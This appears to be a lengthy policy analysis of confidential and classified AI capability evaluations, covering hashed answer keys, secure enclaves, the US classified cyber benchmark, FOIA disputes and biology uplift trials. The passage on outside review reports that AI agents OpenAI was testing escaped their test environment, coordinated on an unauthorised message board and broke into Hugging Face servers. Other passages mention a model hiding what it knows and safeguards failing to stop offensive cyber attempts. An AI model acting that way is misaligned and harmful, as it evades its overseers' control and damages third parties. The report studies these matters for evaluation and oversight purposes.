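Several experts build the test together. Each writes questions and hashes each answer together with the text of its question, so that an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes for the whole test. An auditor then sends each expert the others' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and return hashes of their answers. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without reading any answers.

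The method works only for exact answers. "Saint Louis" has a completely different hash from "St. Louis", so a model could know the city and still be marked wrong. Two experts who spelled it differently would appear to disagree, and the auditor would throw out a good question. Bricman therefore recommends questions with one obscure but unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. That rules out asking for plans, explanations or troubleshooting, where a model's help would matter most.

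The answers also have to be hard to guess. Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying every name on a list of 1,000 cities would then take at most about 17 hours, or roughly an hour with 16 cores. Marking a 1,000-question test would also take about 17 hours on one core.

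A language model can shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first. If it names St. Louis only once in 100 attempts, it will probably fail the test as normally scored, yet someone who hashes all 100 replies will find the right one within two hours. Bricman replies that the aim is to make such searches take enough computation to be unattractive, and that a model that finds the answer in 100 attempts arguably had some of the knowledge already. This defence is fair for an ordinary hazardous fact but weaker for a classified one, because anyone who finds a match learns that their guess was right, and a cleared grader may not give out that confirmation.

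Bricman says that hashing does not stop a developer from lying about its score in either direction, or a model from hiding what it knows. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the evidence, might one day deal with false reporting, but he calls the idea speculative.

The questions also stay readable, which makes them an attention hazard, and conspicuously hiding the answers may make the subject more tempting. He suggests adding many less sensitive questions as a distraction, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while missing all the sensitive ones, or score 10% by getting only those right. He considers both cases extremely unlikely but possible.

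### Secure computing

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) sets out a more ambitious goal, in which the owners of a test T and a model M would jointly calculate the model's score, Eval(T, M), without revealing T or M to each other. This would prevent the developer from tuning its model to the questions and the test's owner from writing questions to make that particular model fail. The paper leaves for later study how anyone would know that a hidden test was truthful.

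Recent pilots have used secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside computer chips. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company operating the computer cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Before sending its encrypted files, each party checks this fingerprint against the code it agreed to. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

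In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Five rows are far too few to measure a model, so the trial tested only the procedure.

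Two years later, Trask and colleagues reported the first such test in which each side had a real secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, supplied reserve questions from its AILuminate safety test that no model had processed. The questions covered weapons and cyberattacks as well as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions, decrypted the replies and graded them. Google received a confidential report but, according to MINT Research, nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

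Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a slightly weaker claim. In the full design, each side inspects the other's code, or at least verifies that any hidden parts cannot send data out. Converting Google's code to allow this would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not check. It also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding, and in this pilot the cloud operator was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. Google would probably have had to subvert its own system to read them, but AVERI could not fully rule that out.

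In the pilot, AVERI's staff also didn't have to decide whether a technical procedure would work, which is the hardest part of grading. AILuminate tests whether a model produces harmful content, so they only had to recognise replies that broke the rules. To grade a weapons knowledge test, they would have needed the restricted answers, and they, instead of Google, would have held the model's correct replies. A qualified person still has to read the hazardous text, even though the enclave changes who holds it.

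Another limit is that the pilot ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

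CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the agreement covers tests whose data must stay confidential for reasons that may include national security. The announcement reports no test on classified material. Encryption alone does not make a commercial data centre an approved place for government secrets.

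### Questions that models have not seen

Google DeepMind and NIST hide test questions mainly to keep them out of training data, and secondarily because the contents may be sensitive. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research points out that the study concerned mathematical reasoning and that its abstract doesn't include that figure, so the proportion is uncertain. The double-blind report also cites 2026 research in which leaked questions inflated scores more with greater leakage and in larger models.

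A score inflated by leaked questions makes a model look better than it is on most benchmarks, but more dangerous than it is on a weapons test, which is the safer mistake. Leakage can also lower the score, if a developer that knows the questions trains its model to refuse them or applies the kind of narrow unlearning that was possible with WMDP. A low score is therefore more believable when the developer has not seen the test. If the answer key leaks as well, the model may learn the hazardous material itself.

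This benefit shrinks each time the test is used. Once an evaluator has sent the questions to a developer's servers, their secrecy depends on the developer's promises, and testing each new model exposes them again. MLCommons keeps reserve questions to replace the ones it has used. The owners of a weapons test will find that harder, because only a few people can write the questions, and even fewer can if the answers are classified.

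## When the benchmark itself is secret

Most of the restricted tests described so far have a public warning threshold. Anthropic, for example, publishes the threshold for its long virology tasks, even though outsiders cannot read the tasks. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a test of AI models with a classified threshold, and the government has since withheld the rules for using it as well.

### What the order requires

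The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order is about computer security. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

The first was to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

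The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies. The developer can also help choose these partners, which may get the model well before the public does.

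The order does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Tests of weapons knowledge still depend on other arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements with developers.

The order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. One sentence directs the agencies to determine it, and the next assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, this wording lets the NSA director set the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*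 (2026) assumes that the director does both.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer may therefore decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

Declining may be risky, though. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control letter that led it to switch off two models. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, as Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration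 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, which fairly describes the pressure on developers. But the letter to Anthropic relied on export-control law, and both steps came before the August deadline for building the classified benchmark, so they reveal little about how officials use its results.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

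Officials went through the framework with company staff the next day. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. That definition could be broader than the order's cyber threshold. The government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

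Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes a test more relevant, because the government examines nearly the same model that customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems before release.

The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering adding them. An early warning would be most useful for these models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

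Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for early access. It stated that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and could not release any part of them. In such cases the government supplies an index that describes each record and gives a legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

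| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law requires secrecy), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners for a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

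The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, so the government is treating the framework as classified, though one of its own officials seemed to call it unclassified in August. The official may have been imprecise, or someone may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, every company employee who read it that day needed a clearance.

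The claim under Exemption 5 is also open to question. The exemption protects, among other things, drafts and advice that come before a decision, which fits the draft executive order better than a framework the White House had called complete. But the exemption also covers presidential communications, and the government may be relying on that.

The emails show that the government was approving partners more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials say they drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. A hospital or bank that was not already a customer of the right AI company may therefore have had little chance of early access.

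### What secrecy protects

A developer that knew the tasks in the benchmark could train its model to fail them. The developer would have a motive, because the government can have access to a covered model for up to a month, and the model can then go first to partners that officials helped to choose. Answers that leak online can also make a model look more capable than it is, as they did on public hacking challenges.

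The tasks could also reveal what the government knows. Hickok, who opposes most of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. For example, a task might require a model to break into a common type of router through a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't found. Publishing the task would alert the manufacturer, but it would also alert criminals and show foreign intelligence services that the NSA knows about the flaw.

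These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but the argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it, but outsiders may be able to estimate it anyway. For example, if three models scored 60, 70 and 80 on a public hacking test and only the third went through a restricted release, anyone could guess that the classified threshold corresponds to a public score between 70 and 80. To prevent this, the government would also have to hide which models it had designated, but customers waiting for a delayed model would probably notice.

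Neither argument justifies withholding all seven pages of the framework, unless every page describes the tasks or the threshold. The order lists what the framework should cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government should publish the categories of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA director decides. An adversary would learn almost nothing new from a broad category such as "finding unknown flaws in widely used software".

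A secret benchmark is more like a school exam than a car safety test. Exam questions stay secret until the day of the exam, but teachers and pupils know the syllabus. Critics often point out that governments do not approve medicines or test cars in secret, but that comparison is only partly fair because a foreign spy gains little from the details of a crash test.

A columnist at Semafor doubts the government has much to hide so far. He thinks private companies know far more about AI safety than officials do, and that the guidelines mainly give the government a head start on what is coming. He agrees that cyber capabilities are worth keeping private, but says secret tests do not inspire confidence. If he is right that the methods are still immature, that strengthens the case for letting qualified outsiders check them.

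### Mistakes in a classified test

An error in a benchmark can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, and a faulty program rejects every solution to five of the tasks. A model that can solve 62% of the tasks should be covered, but its expected score is

0.62 × 95 = 58.9

so it will probably fall below the threshold. On a public benchmark, a developer whose model had solved one of those five tasks could show that the grading was wrong. On a classified one, the developer may see only the total, or only the government's decision.

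Nobody outside government has identified an error in the NSA's benchmark, but outsiders could not find one if it existed. Protect Democracy's complaint offers a recent example of outside review catching problems elsewhere. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and how some 700 had joined the attack.

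Protect Democracy argues that AI safety depends on this sort of prompt disclosure, and that the companies and evaluators now working on the problem cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it. The second point is hard to dispute. But the investigators learned what they did because OpenAI gave them access, and the public did not need to see all the transcripts. The government could invite cleared reviewers to examine its benchmark without publishing it. The example supports outside review more strongly than full publication.

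Other government findings became harder to obtain at about the same time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI, as the centre was then called, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He cited its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of findings that had helped researchers and businesses. He also supported the NSA's involvement, so he was objecting to the loss of CAISI's public work rather than to classified testing.

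The pause was partial. In an August letter complaining that certain results no longer appeared, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted a July evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The evaluation found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST has since posted an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A government that publishes mainly on foreign models leaves its public with less information about the American models people there use most.

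### Independent assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but consultation alone doesn't give them the data, the time or the duty to check the director's decision.

Its proposal would add assessors who can legally see everything. The Defense Department would designate some federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres do long-term research for government agencies and often hold classified contracts. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff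 with experience in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the department.

The federation compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services. In FedRAMP, outside assessors examine a service, but the government decides whether to authorise it. Cleared federal agencies would likewise make the final decision on AI models. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility, for example, could see whether it qualifies.

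Such centres could fix several weaknesses of a classified test. Two centres could grade the same replies separately and report how often they agreed, or one could rerun the benchmark and look for broken tasks. They would also avoid much of the wait for clearances.

The federation stresses that the centres have no financial stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from AI developers. This makes them independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was poor. Congress or another agency could reduce this problem by choosing the assessors or receiving their reports directly.

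An extra reviewer also takes time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. The federation considers the burden manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. The burden would be smaller if the centres reviewed the benchmark once or twice a year instead of checking every result. The public would still not see the centres' findings unless the government agreed to release an unclassified summary.

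### Who knows the rules

The best-supported complaint is that large companies know more than small ones. Three laboratories commented on the draft, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor's reporting, noted that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview.

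More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

The White House has a partial answer. An official said in August that it was engaging with "many more" companies than the three, and Axios' sources expected many developers with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A small company with a weak model may never need the rules, but one that is catching up needs to know when a release might take a month longer, and its investors would like to know too. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it doesn't know what the government measures or what happens if the model is covered.

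Unpublished rules are also easier to apply unevenly. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and should not get the benefit of the doubt. If two developers with similar models were treated differently, outsiders could not tell, because the records are withheld, whether one had scored higher on the benchmark or had displeased an official.

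### Sharing models with foreign governments

Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the matter as unresolved, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Whether the UK's AI Security Institute gets early access to American models, as it has for some in the past, affects the quality of testing. When it and CAISI examine the same model, each can catch what the other missed. Protect Democracy describes the 30 days of government access under the order as exclusive. The order does not use that word, but it places the period before a model goes to "other trusted partners". If the British institute counts as such a partner, it would get the model only after the American review. If it counts as neither a partner nor part of the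 US government, it might have to wait for the public release, unless it made its own arrangement with the developer.

Export controls could add another obstacle, since the Commerce Department showed in June that it could require a licence for foreign access to a model. The two institutes still worked together on the July evaluation of Kimi K3, but that was a Chinese company's model, so it remains unclear what they may do with an American one.

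There is a reasonable case for limiting access at first, because every extra government that holds an unreleased model is another place where someone could steal it, and each might use the model's hacking ability for its own intelligence work. But Hickok argues that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. A British or German official has little reason to accept a classified result from an agency that also spies abroad. Sharing the test with allies would be one way to earn that trust.

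### What outsiders can check

When a test is restricted, the public's main source is usually the system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its safety tests. Readers can compare a model's score with the threshold and with the previous model's score. They can also check older cards to see when a test or a whole subject disappeared, as the nuclear sections did from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards.

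Even a simple detail such as the number of tasks can be valuable. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 3 points with 1,000. Publishing the number of tasks in a classified benchmark would not disclose any exploits, and a reader who knew only that there were 100 would know not to make much of a two-point difference in scores.

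STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, turns this idea into a checklist. Developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, and how they tried to get the best performance out of the model. They should also report the model's scores with a measure of uncertainty, compare them with those of people or some other baseline, and explain how the results led to their conclusion, including what result would have changed their minds.

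Most details of how a test was run can be public even if the questions are not. A developer can disclose whether it switched off the model's safeguards, how many times it ran each question and whether the human comparison group had internet access. Almost none of this information is public for the NNSA's tests of Claude. Some of that secrecy may be necessary for nuclear weapons, but disclosing the number of testers seems unlikely to reveal anything sensitive.

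Little in the checklist is specific to chemistry or biology, so the NSA could use much of it for its cyber benchmark. The agency could publish the number of tasks, the share graded automatically, the tools the model had and the margin of error, while keeping the tasks and threshold classified.

STREAM measures how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A careful classified test would therefore score worse than a poor test described thoroughly. However, a full, honest report makes a poor test easier to recognise.

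What readers can learn from an independent body's statement about the hidden parts depends on what the reviewers saw. If they read only the developer's summary, they can confirm that the public version matches it, but not that the summary is right. METR and Redwood worked from transcripts and published their own account of the OpenAI incident, so readers could compare it with the company's. A useful statement about a classified test would need to specify whether the reviewers read the questions and replies, regraded any replies, and were free to publish their disagreements.

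### What companies may leave out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk to include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as certain cyberattacks.

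A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers learn much more from a note that a company removed "the names of three pathogens for public safety" than from a missing page with no explanation.

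Keeping the full version helps only if the company has it. Anthropic has no classified questions or graded replies from the NNSA. The California law applies to developers and cannot make the NNSA or the NSA publish anything.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

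The AI Office is supposed to get the report without redactions, so it can check far more than the public can. But the code makes an exception where national security laws that apply to the developer require redactions. An American company could therefore send the AI Office its full biology results but have to remove a classified finding about nuclear weapons or hacking. The AI Office would then have to decide what to do about the model without that finding.

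## How much the restrictions weaken the results

An official who has to judge a model without seeing the classified test findings has a score for only part of the test. Some arithmetic shows how much the missing part can matter.

Suppose evaluators may test 80% of a dangerous task, and a model scores 70% on that part. If c is the content coverage, s the score on the tested part and u the unknown score on the rest, then

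score on the whole task = c × s + (1 − c) × u

Suppose a test covers 80% of the material and a model scores 70% on that part. Its score on all the material could be anywhere from 56%, if it knows nothing about the untested fifth, to 76%, if it knows all of it. If the warning threshold is 70%, evaluators can't tell whether the model is above or below it.

Adding questions on the permitted 80% would not narrow the range of possible overall scores, because its width always equals the untested share. The model is certain to reach the 70% threshold only if it scores at least 87.5% on the tested part, and certain to fall short only if it scores below 62.5%. If only 60% of the material could be tested, even a perfect score on that part would not prove that the model reached the threshold.

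Evaluators leave topics out because the answers are secret or dangerous, not at random, so the model's 70% on the visible part is not a fair estimate of its score on the hidden part. Secret or dangerous answers are usually rarer in training data, which suggests a lower score, although a model that reasons well may work some of them out.

The example also assumes that the test is known to cover 80% of the task. An uncleared author can't know how much of a nuclear task a test covers, and a cleared one may not be allowed to say. If the coverage could be anything from 60% to 90%, the possible range for the whole task widens to 42–82%.

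### Ruling help in and ruling it out

Building a weapon is roughly a chain of steps that all have to work, so doing well on one step can't make up for failing another, as it can in an average score. Suppose there are ten independent steps, evaluators may test only eight of them, and a model gets its user through each of those eight 90% of the time. The chance of getting through all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance of completing the whole chain is also about 43% if the two untested steps always succeed, but zero if either always fails. The results from the tested steps therefore set an upper limit on the chance of success, but no lower limit above zero.

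Showing that a model can help with a dangerous task requires different evidence from showing that it cannot. One well-documented case can establish that a model helps with a step, if people who have the model complete the step and similar people without it do not. The rest of the task can stay untested, although the claim that those people would end up with a weapon is a much bigger one. Showing that the model cannot help requires evidence about every step, every route and every plausible user, and a gap in any of them leaves the question open.

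A model's failure on a single tested step can still show that it could not enable a user to complete the whole process, but only under three demanding conditions. Every route must include that step. The user must have no other way past it, such as buying a finished product or asking a knowledgeable friend. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's best performance, because otherwise the failure may reflect weak testing.

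Anthropic used roughly this logic in a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The grading guide listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the model wrote better procedures than those with only the internet, but their procedures averaged 4.3 critical errors. Even the best one contained two, so none would have worked as written.

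That is good evidence that the model could not supply this procedure in 16 hours, but weaker evidence about a person with a year, who could try the procedure, see it fail and look for the mistake. Anthropic had set its warning level at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, which makes sense because a warning that required zero errors would come too late.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes a much weaker attempt to rule out help from a model. Twenty novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, ten with the Beam model and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report calls the study not statistically significant but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. One non-zero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores as high as 45%. Everyone in the trial also had a model, so it did not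 measure what novices could do without one.

Readers often mistake a finding of "no significant difference" for proof of no difference. To rule out a harmful effect, researchers have to decide how large an effect they could tolerate and then show that the upper end of their estimated range falls below that size. They can almost never do this with a small trial.

The decision rule in the Amazon study that Gupta and colleagues describe is designed to avoid false alarms. An improvement in the plans counted as material only if it was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they revised an old one. Radiological planning passed, which is convincing evidence that the model helped, and Amazon added protections and retested the model before wider release. The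 three other fields did not pass, but the model could still have given substantial help in them. For instance, the operational parts of chemical plans improved when people revised them with the model.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

The nearest thing to a direct check on predictive validity is a trial in which people do harmless work that resembles the dangerous kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Between June and August 2025, both groups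 worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a person finished three tasks that represent the core of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

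So few people finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or might have more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

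The finer measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the others reached the step. A model fitted after the fact to all five tasks in the trial estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

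Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect on the novices. That seems fair for the models and people in the trial, but a later analysis of the same trial shows why it would be a mistake to apply the conclusion to the models of late 2026.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Participants in this task had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way of joining them before starting any lab work. The original analysis had marked 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success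 rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% found by counting all 56. The lower figure had made poor manual technique look like the main obstacle.

So some of the apparent lack of manual skill was due to bad advice on a subtask that involves no manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A laboratory trial takes so long that nobody would still choose the models it tested by the time the results are ready. According to METR (2026), this one took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is not extreme compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions.

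### High scores and modest help

Novices do much better with AI when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* found that they were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. The study used models from the same period as the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with a science or engineering background were each randomly assigned one condition and usually one task. The novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. This is less surprising given that the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

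*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, with planning somewhere in between. The review cites two earlier trials, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research institute RAND, that found no significant improvement in biological attack plans. Both trials used models that are now very old.

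The four cases below compare a model's score on a written test with what people did using the model. *LLM novice uplift* reports the written score for the first case, which comes from the leading model of early 2025.

| Model | Written test | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models | The leading one beat 94% of expert virologists | 5.2% of novices finished the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% without AI |
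| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% on virology with images; experts 22% | PhD biologists' procedures averaged 4.3 critical errors |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% on the same test | None of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps |
| Beam | 61% on practical work with pathogens; experts 31% | Nine of ten novices scored zero on a planning task |

In every row, the model outscores the experts on the test, but its users still fall well short. An expert-level score on a virology test is therefore a poor guide to whether a novice using the model will succeed. Strictly, predictive validity means that models with higher scores help users more, and the table can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to test weak and strong models in the same trial. Anthropic's virology trial comes closest, but people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 of an earlier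 group using the older Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group and slightly different conditions, that difference may be chance.

The Amazon study also suggests that the quality of a model's answers is an unreliable measure of how much they help. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans passed the test for uplift.

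A laboratory trial also doesn't measure real danger directly. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting notice. It also gave people only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is a well-informed judgement, but no one has a way to check it.

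### What reviewers make of the companies' tests

For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Nearly all the public question sets were saturated. Like Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, Ho and Berg found low scores reassuring but high scores very ambiguous.

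They rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above the others because it tests practical know-how. They were more critical of ProtocolQA, in which models look for errors inserted into published procedures, because an attacker could look up the correct version.

Secrecy explains only some of what Ho and Berg could not assess. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave a baseline of 25% and a danger threshold of five times the baseline, which taken literally is 125%. That might make sense on a scale that goes above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale, and revealing its maximum seems unlikely to help a terrorist. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies had published nothing on whether they ran such tests.

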